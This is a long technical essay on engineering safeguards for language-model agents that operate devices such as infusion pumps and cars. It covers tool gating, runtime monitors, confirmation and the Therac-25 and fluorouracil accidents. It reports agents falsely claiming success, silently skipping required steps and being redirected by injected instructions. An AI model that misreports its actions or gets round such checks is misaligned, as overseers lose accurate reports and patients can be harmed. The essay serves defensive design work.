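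The home-automation results come from one run per case, and the researchers wrote the answer key themselves. Only small models had high failure rates, and these models matter mainly to a builder who wants the model to run inside the device without a network. But a large model can also act on an impossible request. Sonnet 5 acted on none of the 39 in the benchmark, though that result is compatible with a true failure rate of several percent. In a later test on a live system, a user asked it to turn on the living-room lights when the living-room door opened. The site had no door sensor, and the system switched on every light in the house. This was one case, judged by one person.

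### When the needed tool is missing

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests in-car assistants with 58 tools and 19 written rules, using another language model to play the driver. In 90 of the tasks, it removes a tool, a tool parameter or part of a tool's output, so that the agent cannot do what the driver asks. The agent must admit this to pass.

GPT-5 did best, passing 74% of individual runs and 60% of tasks in all three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most reliable model on ordinary tasks, but here it scored 59% and 48%. GPT-4.1 scored 39% and 31%. GPT-5 failed 26% of individual runs, so Kirmayr and colleagues overstate the problem when they say on the project's website that the best model hallucinates 40% of the time. The 40% is the share of tasks that GPT-5 failed at least once in three runs.

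The 26% combines missing tools with missing parameters and missing information, so it doesn't measure how often an agent replaces one tool with another. The simulated driver also caused some of the failures. In a separate test with five runs per task, the driver's errors alone made GPT-5 fail eight of the 90 tasks.

One published trace shows a substitution. The driver asked for the sunroof to be half open. The rules allow this only if the sunshade is fully open or opening at the same time, but the researchers had removed the sunshade tool. GPT-4.1 called the sunroof tool twice, first with 100% and then with 50%, and told the driver that the sunshade was fully open. Under the written rules, the car blocks the sunroof in this situation, but the simulated car opened it.

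When GPT-5 couldn't carry out a secondary step, such as a compulsory weather check, it tended to continue without reporting the omission. It did this more often than it falsely reported success. If the pump's wristband scanner broke, an agent that behaved this way would start the infusion without telling the nurse that it had skipped `scan_patient`.

### Offering only the operations that are valid now

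Before each turn, the pump's software can read the pump's state and give the model only the tools in the matching row of the table. It should check the state again when a call arrives, because air may enter the line while the model is writing.

Changing the list of available tools to match the device's state stops every call that is wrong because of that state, including `start` during an air alarm and `select_drug` while the pump is running. The alternative is to describe the state to the model and trust its judgement. Afroze and colleagues gave models detailed rules for each situation, such as refusing to unlock the doors at highway speed. GPT-4o and two newer Gemini models still executed two or three of the 161 commands they should have held back. The researchers conclude that separate software should check tool permissions and the vehicle's state before any command runs. None of these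 studies compares the same agent with a fixed tool list and a changing one, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The list costs little to run and may even save money by shortening the input, since tool definitions take up about 10,000 tokens of every input in *CAR-bench*. Most of the work is in writing and maintaining the table. If a developer forgets to include `pause` in the row for a running pump, the agent can't stop the infusion when a doctor asks it to.

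The list also lets through operations that are allowed in the current state but nobody wants. For example, after the agent sets the rate, the nurse might ask, "Is it ready to start?" If the agent mistakes this for an instruction and calls `start`, the call passes because `start` is allowed and the required earlier steps are done.

Hiding a tool can also cause the kind of substitution that *CAR-bench* found. An agent asked to give 6 mL at once that can't find `give_bolus` could instead deliver it by calling `set_rate` with 360 mL/h and letting the pump run for a minute. It would probably help to tell the model that boluses are unavailable and why, and to give it a way to report that it can't do what the nurse asked. The software can also compare the agent's reply with the calls it made. Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, built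 such a check for *CAR-bench* agents. It rejects a reply such as "I have closed all windows" if no call closed them. This would catch the false claim about the sunshade, but it wouldn't undo the opening of the sunroof.

### Narrow tools in place of general ones

A `send_command` tool that passes any text to the pump would let the agent do anything the pump can do. The seven separate tools already limit the agent, and a developer can narrow them further. For example, `give_bolus` accepts any volume from the agent. A `give_ordered_bolus` tool could read the volume from the prescription instead, so it would fail whenever the prescription had no bolus.

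Narrow tools therefore prevent some wrong operations, but they take more programming, and each new kind of order may need a new tool. They also cause mistakes when too many are alike. If a developer adds `give_loading_dose` and `give_rescue_dose`, the agent has two more tools it could call by mistake.

Fewer tools are better for handling the verb "reduce". If the pump has only `set_rate`, which takes the new rate, the model can't choose the wrong tool for "reduce by 2". It can still calculate the wrong rate, but a check can compare that rate with the order. A tool that lowers the rate by 2 would also be unsafe to repeat, because two calls would take the pump from 6.0 to 2.0 mL/h.

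### Exact matching of identifiers

A program can reject any call whose device or patient identifier doesn't exactly match a known one. Bouchekir and colleagues go further and accept an identifier only if an earlier tool response in the same conversation contained it, so the agent can't use one it invented. This check is a simple lookup that takes almost no computation.

Their complete system needs far more computation because it has 25 such checks, uses a second model to review doubtful cases and makes the agent revise its calls. It used 362,000 tokens per attempt and 19.2 seconds per turn, compared with 82,000 tokens and 3.2 seconds for the organisers' baseline. On 30 hidden *CAR-bench* tasks, it raised the share of tasks passed in all three runs from 50.0% to 53.3%, a difference of one task. The system, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did best on tasks with something missing, passing 90%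 of individual runs, but there were only ten of those tasks. The researchers did not test the identifier check separately.

Exact matching does little against substitution. In the home-automation study, the models issued 70 commands in response to impossible requests, and 53 of them named a device that existed on the site. Kasnesis and colleagues point out that restricting the output to valid identifiers would not have blocked these 53. For the other 17, the restriction would have forced the models to pick a real device unless they could still return an empty list.

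The check has to compare the identifier in the call with the pump and patient for this task. A check against a list of all the hospital's pumps would miss a call to the pump at the next bed, which also has a valid identifier. Better still, the nurse can scan the pump before the task begins. The software can then attach that pump's identifier to every call, so the tools no longer need it as a parameter and the agent doesn't choose the pump.

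### Confirming irreversible operations

Confirmation means that the software holds a tool call until a person approves it. It can catch a wrong call that passes every automatic check, because the nurse who made the request knows what she asked for. But it takes her time and attention, and people who have to approve many routine calls may start approving them without reading them.

A program with a fixed list of operations that need approval, rather than the model, should decide when to ask for confirmation. In the car study, 20 commands needed confirmation, such as a passenger's request to unlock all the doors. GPT-4o recognised 16 of them, the two Gemini models 19 each, and Llama 3.2 3B none. The program would not miss any operation on its list. `give_bolus` belongs on the pump's list because nobody can take the drug back. `pause` belongs there too, even though the nurse can restart the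 pump, because stopping this drug suddenly is dangerous.

A fixed list doesn't help with ambiguous requests. Bouchekir and colleagues note that code can check whether the agent asked a question and got a "yes", but it can't determine whether the agent should have asked. Their system did worst on ambiguous requests, passing four of ten tasks in all three runs.

The software should write the confirmation question from the tool call, for example "Give 6 mL (480 micrograms) all at once?" If the agent writes "Shall I give the 6 mL now?" instead, a nurse who expects an infusion of 6 mL per hour may well agree. Her approval should cover that one call and then expire. Otherwise, if the pump's response gets lost, the agent could use the same approval for a second bolus.

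### Reading the choice from inside the model

All of these checks examine a call after the model has written it or limit what it can write. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tried to predict which tool the model would choose before it wrote the call. When a model processes a request, it produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. For each tool, the researchers averaged the hidden states from two or three example requests to get a "tool vector". They predicted that the model would choose the tool whose vector was closest to the hidden states for a new request.

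The vectors seem to capture something the model uses. In eight models, adding the difference between two tools' vectors to the hidden state switched the call to the intended tool for 56% to 78% of the pairs tested. A call was also more likely to be wrong when the request was about equally close to two vectors.

A builder could use this signal as an alarm before the model writes anything. On a standard benchmark, its AUROC was 0.74 to 0.79 for three models. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong call gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An alarm in this range might catch 70% of wrong calls while also stopping 30% of correct ones. For one of the models, which made 19 errors in 495 calls, such an alarm would catch about 13 errors and stop about 143 correct calls.

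Even this is probably too optimistic. Each model made only 10 to 19 errors, nearly all on tasks where at least two of the available tools had example requests. Predicting errors only from whether a task was of this kind gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. Within those tasks, the hidden-state signal scored only 0.51 to 0.63, which is close to chance. When Wu and colleagues replaced the most doubtful calls with the tool that the vectors predicted, accuracy fell for every model.

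The method is also weaker when tools are similar, which is where a device builder needs it most. With ten similar tools, the vectors identified the right one for 43% to 77% of requests, depending on the model. A simple program that compared only the text of the requests managed 75%. The probabilities that the model gave to each tool's full name were better at detecting wrong choices, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.89, but calculating them took more than twice as long as processing the prompt. For now, hidden states might help a team find confusing pairs of tools during development, but they aren't reliable enough to detect wrong operations on a pump in use.

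### The checks applied to `give_bolus`

Suppose the nurse asks for the ordered infusion and the agent calls `give_bolus` with 6.0. The list of allowed operations stops the call only if the software builds the list from the order as well as the pump's state. A stopped pump with no alarm can physically give a bolus, so a list based on the pump alone would include `give_bolus`. Identifier matching doesn't catch the error, since the pump and patient are correct.

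The problem is harder if the order does include a bolus. Suppose the doctor allows one bolus of 2 mL, or 160 micrograms, if the patient's blood pressure falls below a stated limit. The table covers this case and some others.

| Wrong call | List of allowed operations | `give_ordered_bolus` in place of `give_bolus` | Identifier matching | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mL bolus, none ordered | stops it | stops it | passes it | nurse can stop it |
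| Ordered bolus repeated after a lost response | stops it, using the pump's log | stops it if the tool reads the log | passes it | nurse can stop it, but may think the first one failed |
| 2 mL bolus while blood pressure is normal | passes it | passes it | passes it | nurse can stop it |
| Ordered bolus sent to the next bed's pump | passes it if that patient's order also allows one | passes it if that patient's order also allows one | stops it if the task is tied to one pump | nurse can stop it if she sees the pump's identifier |
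| `set_rate` with 360 mL/h for one minute | passes it | passes it | passes it | passes it, unless rate changes need approval |

The tolerance on the rate stops the call in the last row. To prevent the bolus at normal blood pressure, the team could connect the software to the blood pressure monitor and offer the bolus tool only when the reading is below the doctor's limit. Without that connection, the nurse is the only safeguard, so the confirmation screen should show the doctor's condition for giving the bolus next to the dose.

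## Detecting a wrong order

In the pump example, a `start` sent too early is the same call as a `start` sent at the right time. Neither has parameters, the pump is stopped with no alarm in both cases, and the table of allowed operations lists `start`. A check applied to one call at a time must therefore accept both or reject both. Distinguishing them requires knowing whether the agent has already set a rate for this patient.

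That knowledge can come from a record of the trace, or from the device's state if it holds enough information. This pump's state doesn't, because the pump stores a rate without recording which patient it was set for. The 20 mL/h left over from the previous patient therefore looks the same as a rate set for the current one.

### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traced three of the overdoses to specific software errors. In all three, the operator's inputs were valid, and the harm came from their sequence and timing.

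The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays, and a turntable moved different equipment into the beam for each. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices*, a later account, that the beam current was about 100 times as high for X-rays as for electrons because a filter in the X-ray equipment absorbed so much of the beam. That filter was out of the beam when the turntable was in the electron position.

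On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the entry and pressed return through the other fields. The screen showed the right values and the message "beam ready", so she turned on the beam. The prescription was for 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later. In April the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

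Leveson and Turner explain the fault roughly as follows:

1. When the operator first reached the bottom of the screen, the software treated data entry as complete. It loaded the settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
2. Within those 8 seconds, she changed the mode to electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen.
3. The routine that set the magnets looked for edits only at the beginning, so it missed the change.
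4. Another routine, running at the same time, read the new mode and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. Apparently nothing compared the turntable's position with the beam settings.

The missing rule was that the beam must stay off until the machine has applied the latest edit. The pump needs almost the same rule, so its precedence table requires a `set_rate` after the latest `select_drug`. An agent could also trigger this kind of fault more easily than a typist, because it can write several calls in one turn and send them milliseconds apart.

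At Yakima, Washington, the dangerous moment was much shorter. During set-up, the software repeatedly added 1 to a counter and checked the turntable whenever the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero and the software skipped the check. According to Leveson and Turner, the operator pressed "set" at exactly that moment, and the machine fired its full beam with the turntable in a position meant only for lining up the patient.

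Such faults are hard to find by testing. After the first Tyler accident, the manufacturer's engineers ran the machine for a day without reproducing the problem. The hospital's physicist reproduced it after the second accident, but only once he had practised typing fast enough. Leveson and Turner quote an official of the US Food and Drug Administration who concluded that testing was unlikely to find every error of this kind and that designers must prevent catastrophic results when one occurs. In the older Therac-20, the same software error only blew fuses, because separate circuits kept the beam off.

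### A monitor for the pump

A monitor is a program that reads events one at a time and keeps track of what has happened so far. The simplest kind is a state machine, which consists of a list of states and the events that lead from one to another. This one covers the pump's precedence rules:

| Monitor's state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| New task | `read_order` | Order only |
| New task | `scan_patient` | Wristband only |
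| Order only | `scan_patient`, same patient | Identified |
| Wristband only | `read_order`, same patient | Identified |
| Identified | `select_drug` | Drug selected |
| Drug selected | `set_rate` | Rate set |
| Rate set | `select_drug` | Drug selected |
| Rate set | `start` | Running |
| Running | `pause`, or the pump stops itself | Rate set |
| Running | closing report | Finished |

The monitor changes state only when the device confirms that a call succeeded. If the pump rejects a rate, or its response is lost, the monitor stays in "Drug selected". If the model writes `set_rate` and `start` in the same turn, the software has to send `set_rate` first and wait for the pump to confirm the rate before sending `start`.

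Repeating a call that changes nothing, such as reading an unchanged order, leaves the state as it was. The monitor rejects a `select_drug`, `set_rate`, `start` or closing report that arrives too early. Here it is on the correct trace and on the trace with the early `start`:

| Step | Correct trace | State afterwards | Faulty trace | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_order` | Order only | `read_order` | Order only |
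| 2 | `scan_patient` | Identified | `scan_patient` | Identified |
| 3 | `select_drug` | Drug selected | `select_drug` | Drug selected |
| 4 | `set_rate`, 6.0 | Rate set | `start` | rejected, still Drug selected |
| 5 | `start` | Running | `set_rate`, 6.0 | Rate set |
| 6 | closing report | Finished | closing report | rejected, still Rate set |

The monitor blocked the only `start` in the faulty trace, so the pump isn't running and the monitor rejects the last event. The agent has to call `start` again before it can finish. If the monitor raised an alarm instead of blocking the call, the pump would already be delivering 20 mL/h at step 4.

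Temporal logic expresses the same rules as formulas. "No `start` until `set_rate` has succeeded" becomes

¬start W rate_ok

where ¬ means "not", W means "weak until", and rate_ok is the pump's confirmation of a rate. The "weak" means that the rate need never arrive, as long as `start` never happens either. This formula has a gap, because one confirmed rate satisfies it for the rest of the trace, even if the agent then selects a different drug. A better version looks backwards from each `start`:

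start(p) → (¬select_drug S rate_ok(p))

S means "since". The agent may start the pump for patient p only if the pump has confirmed a rate for p and nobody has selected a drug since then. Because the rule names the patient, the 20 mL/h confirmed for the previous patient doesn't satisfy it.

An agent that does nothing would satisfy both formulas, so the specification also needs the obligation F start_ok, which means that the pump must eventually start. A monitor can't report a violation of this rule while the agent is still working, because the agent may still call `start`. It can only reject the agent's closing report if the pump hasn't started, or apply a time limit.

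Existing programs can turn such formulas into monitors, which helps when there are many rules or devices. For a pump with seven tools, a table is probably enough, and a nurse can review it.

### When several orders are correct

The pump's rules accept two orders, so a check that compares each trace with one reference sequence rejects one of them. If the agent used both orders equally often, the check would wrongly reject 50% of correct traces.

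The problem grows quickly with the number of independent steps. If the agent also had to check the battery and the bag's barcode, and the four preliminary steps could come in any order, there would be 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 correct sequences, only one of which would match the reference. Real agents don't choose at random, so the false alarm rate depends on which order the agent usually follows. It would be zero if the agent always used the reference order and 100% if it always used another correct one. A model update that changed this order could therefore cause many false alarms for nurses without making the agent any less safe.

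Precedence rules avoid this by leaving unrelated steps unordered. If a hospital wants one fixed sequence, the agent doesn't need to choose the order each time. Ordinary code could run all five steps when the agent calls a single `start_ordered_infusion` tool, which would prevent this kind of ordering error but reduce the agent's flexibility.

### MENTOR: blocking a call and suggesting the next one

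A monitor that only blocks calls can leave an agent stuck repeating the same forbidden call. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also suggests what the agent should do next. The same team created the *MANTRA* benchmark.

One language model translates a written manual into temporal rules, while another writes test traces and labels them as acceptable or not. A program compares these labels with the rules' verdicts, and a third model settles disagreements. This process runs once per manual. The running example is a travel policy. The agent must check the distance before booking, must not book flights under 500 km, and may book business class only in urgent cases when economy is full. The rules track each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit the agent to book a flight from Toronto to Montreal.

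Basic temporal logic can't handle numbers or free text, so Anand and colleagues express the limits on parameters separately. A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, checks each call against these limits and proposes a correction if the call violates any of them.

The system also blocks any call that would make a later violation unavoidable. To identify these calls, it treats the rules as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses the responses. Suppose a hospital required an ordered bolus to be given before the closing report and prohibited boluses after `start`. Calling `start` before giving the bolus would break neither rule immediately, but the agent could not then finish without breaking one. A monitor that checks only the calls made so far would allow the call to `start`.

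When MENTOR blocks a call, it gives the agent the relevant rule and a suitable next call. If the developer controls how the model generates text, MENTOR can also suppress the words of forbidden calls as the model writes them.

Anand and colleagues tested it on eight sets of tasks from three benchmarks, but left one benchmark out of the main results because its scoring ignores the parameters of calls. They ran every task five times and counted it as passed only if all five runs succeeded. These are some of the results with written feedback:

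| Agent | Tasks | Passed without MENTOR | Passed with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | airline | 34% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | retail | 21% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | retail | 23% | 26% |
| Gemma 4 | retail | 16% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 | healthcare | 15% | 82% |
| Qwen3.6 | healthcare | 87% | 92% |

The suggestions seem to matter. AgentSpec, an older system that enforces rules without guiding the agent, raised Gemma 4 to only 19% on the retail tasks, even though its rules came from the same translation process.

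To pass, an agent must finish the task as well as follow the rules, so these figures don't show how many of the remaining failures were dangerous. The rules may also be mistranslated from the manual, even if they agree with the test traces. MENTOR uses a language model to interpret free-text responses, which is a source of error that a pump can avoid by returning fixed codes. Anand and colleagues say that the system can't check what an agent tells people and doesn't suit tasks that require conversation, so it wouldn't catch a false report to the nurse. After a set number of calls, it also lets the agent stop with the task unfinished, which should trigger an alarm on a pump.

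### General rules and harmless runs

A few general rules that suit any agent would take less time to write than rules for every device. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five such rules. Each required approval before one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out or operating a device.

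The evaluation replayed recorded traces through an existing monitor without running any agents. Some traces came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. Others came from STAC, in which a series of harmless-looking calls ends in a harmful one. The rules flagged 347 of the 483 STAC attacks (71.8%) and 1,354 of 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o (70.1%). They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Among harmless banking runs, the false-alarm rate was 79.2%.

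The banking figure is so high because the AgentDojo traces contain no approvals. The user gives only one instruction, at the start, so a rule against unapproved payments flags every payment. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a list of keywords would have worked just as well. The result is therefore weak evidence about temporal rules in general. A rule about earlier events can't work if the log doesn't record them. In τ-bench, by contrast, a customer-service benchmark where the user keeps talking to the agent, 52.5% of traces contained the user's permission before a change.

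More specific rules did better. When the monitor flagged a bank transfer only if the payee had never appeared in the account data, false alarms on harmless runs fell from 44% to 24%, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but the same refinement removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless runs by a range of models. A false-alarm rate of 24% would still be far too high for a nurse who starts dozens of infusions.

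On the pump, a general rule against operating a device without approval would flag every `set_rate` and `start`, unless the log recorded the nurse's request as an approval. The team needs rules written for this pump and a log that records the information those rules check, including each call's patient, time and whether it succeeded. The team should also test the rules on many harmless traces before putting them into use.

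It also matters where the monitor gets its information. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that looked like account data, which defeated the payee rule in 94% of the banking runs it had flagged. They then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name came from a lookup the agent had actually made. This stopped the trick without reducing detection or adding false alarms. The pump's monitor should likewise confirm the rate from the pump itself, never from the agent's text.

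### Skipped calls

The monitor treats a missing `scan_patient` like a late one, since it can't reach "Identified" without a successful scan. If the wristband scanner breaks, the monitor blocks `select_drug` and the agent has to ask for help.

When the monitor blocks `select_drug`, it can't determine whether the agent forgot the scan or would have done it later. If the monitor then reports the missing step to the agent, the agent will probably scan the wristband, and an omission will look like a pure ordering error in the log. A team that wants to count the two separately has to record some traces in a simulator with blocking switched off.

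### Repeated calls after an uncertain response

A lost response leaves the agent unsure whether its call took effect. The operator at Tyler faced a similar problem after the first overdose. The machine displayed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the patient felt another shock.

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested a remedy on two simulated office tasks. One was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The simulator made some calls time out after they had taken effect, showed some changes late and carried out others only in part.

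The researchers put a layer of software between the agent and its tools. After an uncertain response, this layer checks whether the intended change has happened and repeats the call only if it hasn't. Each call also carries an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat and ignore it. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task.

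The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the ordinary agent was instructed to retry without checking. Each condition also had only 25 runs. At the highest fault level, the protected agent scored 100% on the customer task even though a fifth of its runs contained duplicates. The published definition of success covers the account's status and activation time but not the number of messages. A pump test that checked only the final settings would likewise miss a second bolus.

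In a separate experiment, a version that checked but never retried did at least as well as the full method. It completed about 80% of tasks and produced duplicates in 20% of runs, compared with 72% and 28% for the full method. The difference is small, but it supports not retrying when a dose is irreversible. If the pump's log shows that the bolus arrived, the software should report success. If the log is unavailable, it should call the nurse instead of retrying.

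The key must also stay the same when the agent retries a request. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues calculate theirs partly from the time, so a late retry could get a new key and be treated as a new request. For a bolus, the software could build the key from the order number and the dose's number within that order, neither of which changes if the agent retries late.

### Calls based on a state that has changed

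Suppose the agent reads the order for 8 micrograms per minute, and the doctor then lowers it to 5. The agent's calls are in the right order and its arithmetic is correct, but the rate it calculated, 6.0 mL/h, is now 60% too fast. The rule that the agent must reread an order after ten minutes doesn't help if the doctor changes the order after three.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared ways to catch actions that had become unsafe since the agent checked the system. They used sixteen computer-administration tasks, such as restarting a job or granting access, and changed the system after the agent had read it but before it acted. Some changes made the action unsafe and others were harmless. One guard blocked the action if anything in the system had changed, another if the relevant record had a new version number, and another only if the conditions for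 safety no longer held.

All three guards stopped every unsafe action that the safety conditions covered. The first two also blocked 100% and 80% of the 1,600 harmless changes. The third, which tested safety conditions, blocked none of them, but it missed all five extra hazards that its conditions didn't mention.

Timing mattered more than the choice of guard. When the software checked the state first and acted in a separate step, 45.5% of actions were unsafe if the state changed between the two steps, the same as with no check. Zheng and colleagues also tried letting the model supply the version number it had seen. In tests with three small models, this let through unsafe actions in 4.9% of cases, because a model sometimes wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version. When the software recorded the number itself, no unsafe actions got through.

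For the pump, the software should save the order's version at `read_order` and compare it with the current version as part of carrying out `start`. Even a doctor's harmless note would then block the call, but the agent can reread the order in seconds. That delay seems acceptable because the check also catches changes that nobody thought to list, unless staff update the record so often that the agent can never start the infusion. If the dose has changed, the monitor should go back to "Identified", so that the agent has to select the drug and set the rate again. The gateway that Gerlach and Fischer built also rejects outdated proposals.

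### Initialisation order in embedded hardware

Many hardware components work only if software initialises them in the right order. For example, a program may have to configure a sensor and wait for it to settle before its readings are meaningful. Some language-model agents write firmware, the software built into a device, while others operate finished devices. Most of the evidence on initialisation concerns agents that write firmware.

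Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write firmware for 42 tasks on each of three hardware platforms and tested it on real boards. On the first attempt, 28 of the 126 programs compiled but behaved wrongly. Li and colleagues name timing and initialisation among the causes of such failures, though they don't count them separately. The number fell to 6 when the model was given short notes by human experts, but rose to 35 when a language model wrote the notes. The experts had seen the model's failures on these tasks before writing their notes, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new tasks.

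*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) includes five firmware tasks, two of which depend directly on the order of steps. In one, a pressure vessel's controller must keep the vent open until it has valid readings from both the pressure sensor and the door sensor. In the other, a filter must produce three clear readings in a row, then settle for at least 400 milliseconds before the tank drains. Across all five tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 15 runs in simulation when it had to rely on its own tests, and the best locally run model passed 9.

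These figures can't predict how often an agent will misorder calls on a pump. Engineers can review and test firmware before it reaches a patient, and the sequence then stays fixed. An agent operating the pump chooses its sequence again for every task.

A device builder should therefore handle initialisation in firmware rather than leave it to the agent. If the pump's motor needs a self-test after power-on, the firmware should run it and reject `start` until it is complete. The firmware could also erase the stored rate at the end of each patient's infusion and reject `start` until it receives a new one, just as the pressure vessel stays vented until both readings are valid. An early `start` would then have no effect, even if the monitor had failed.

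## Detecting a parameter that is close but unacceptable

A monitor that enforces the pump's precedence rules accepts `set_rate` with 9.0 mL/h as well as with the correct 6.0 mL/h, because both calls come at the right point in the sequence. The operation is also correct, so detecting the error requires checking the rate against this patient's order and the bag on the pump.

Wrong values of this kind are common. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open-weight models on 750 requests from a standard tool-calling benchmark. In 13 of the 14 models accurate enough for the main analysis, the most frequent error was a plausible but wrong value, which appeared in 4% to 9% of calls. Newer models probably make fewer of these errors. Error messages from the tools reveal only some of them. *MCPToolBench++* (2025), another benchmark, lists out-of-range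 map coordinates among the causes of failed calls, but wrong coordinates within the valid range would produce no error message.

### How a value ends up close but wrong

A language model writes a number a few characters at a time, choosing each piece as a likely continuation of the text so far. This process doesn't guarantee that the digits match the order or that the arithmetic is right. If the model doesn't write out its working or call a calculator, its answer to 8 × 60 / 80 is in effect a well-trained guess.

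Such guesses, or rounding, can cause small numerical errors. If the bag held 64 micrograms per millilitre, the right rate would be 7.5 mL/h, and an agent that rounded this to 8 mL/h would give 6.7% too much.

A shifted decimal point can come from outside the model, for example when a speech recogniser transcribes "six point oh" as 60. The model can also introduce one when it converts milligrams to micrograms, by moving the point two or four places instead of three. People make this mistake too. Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022), in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, studied reports of wrong infusion rates in a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki. Of the 11 reports that made the cause clear, six involved a misplaced decimal point. In one, a norepinephrine order of 0.03 mL/h reached the pump as 0.3.

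An agent can drop the minus sign when a tool takes a change instead of a new value. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues, 2025) describes a factory test in which GPT-5 sped up a motor by 10 when the operator had asked it to slow the motor down by 10. The pump's `set_rate` takes the new rate, but an agent asked to reduce a rate of 6.0 by 2 could still add instead of subtract and set 8.0.

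An agent that sets the right number in the wrong unit has usually copied the number without converting it. If the order says 8 micrograms per minute and the agent calls `set_rate`, which takes mL/h, with 8, the patient gets 10.7 micrograms per minute, a third too much. An agent that divides 8 by the concentration of 80 micrograms/mL but forgets to convert minutes to hours sets 0.1 mL/h, a sixtieth of the right rate. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, created similar test faults by keeping a dose's number but changing its unit.

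Finally, a value can be correct for another patient or another time. An agent's input may contain last night's order, tonight's order and a plan for tomorrow, each with its own dose. If the agent copies the wrong dose, it makes no arithmetic mistake, and the value looks as precise and official as the right one.

### A daily rate entered as an hourly one

In 2006 a unit error of this kind killed a cancer patient in Canada. ISMP Canada, a medication safety non-profit, published the most detailed account, *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007).

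On 31 July, a 43-year-old woman came to a clinic for an infusion of fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug. Her doctor had ordered 5,250 mg over four days through a portable pump. The order didn't give a rate, so a nurse had to calculate one. With a concentration of about 45.6 mg/mL, which follows from the other published figures, the calculation was

5,250 mg ÷ 4 days ÷ 24 hours ÷ 45.6 mg/mL = 1.2 mL/h.

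The nurse left out the division by 24 and got 28.8. The nurse saw that this matched a number on the pharmacy label, which seemed to confirm the result. The label showed the volume per 24 hours prominently, with the correct hourly rate in brackets after it. A second nurse, who was on the way to another task and couldn't find a calculator, checked the rate mentally and on a scrap of paper and agreed with it. The pump had no dose limits, and its review screen repeated the values the nurse had entered without showing how long the infusion would last.

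The bag was empty after about four hours. There was no antidote, and the patient died on 22 August. ISMP Canada found seven similar cases involving the same drug, all fatal.

A rate of 28.8 mL/h did not look odd, because other infusions in the clinic ran at similar rates. The match with the label was also no evidence that the rate was right, because the label's 28.8 was the correct value for a different quantity. A program that searched the patient's record for the agent's number and accepted any match would have made the same mistake.

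Several of ISMP Canada's recommendations also apply to agents. One is to put the rate in the order, so that nobody has to calculate it at the bedside. Another is to remove the volume per 24 hours from labels. In a later bulletin, ISMP Canada (2020) described a label with calculation instructions for pharmacy technicians, which nurses had misread as pump settings. A developer can avoid this problem by giving the agent only the fields it needs.

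ISMP Canada also asked for independent double checks, in which the first person doesn't tell the second what result to expect. A check by a second language model isn't independent if that model reads the agent's reasoning before checking the rate. ISMP Canada also asked pump makers to display the duration of the infusion. The bag held about 130 mL, so the screen would have shown roughly four hours instead of four days.

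### Drug libraries and how often staff override them

Many newer pumps have the limits that this one lacked. Their drug libraries can hold soft limits, which trigger a warning that the user can override, and hard limits, which block the infusion until the user changes the rate or stops using the library.

*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The pumps produced about one alert for every three infusions. On average, staff overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts and 97.8% of alerts about a large change from the current rate. Hard limits accounted for 68% of the alerts that led to reprogramming, partly because the study counted every hard-limit alert as leading to reprogramming. The researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps. Their data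 don't show how many overrides were justified, but many probably were, since clinicians often change doses on purpose.

The limits also don't apply when staff run an infusion outside the library. In the data from Souza and colleagues, this happened in 4% of infusions. Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, reported a rate of 11% to 16%. Alamer and Alanazi (2023), in their review *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, mention a hospital where some departments bypassed the library 34% of the time.

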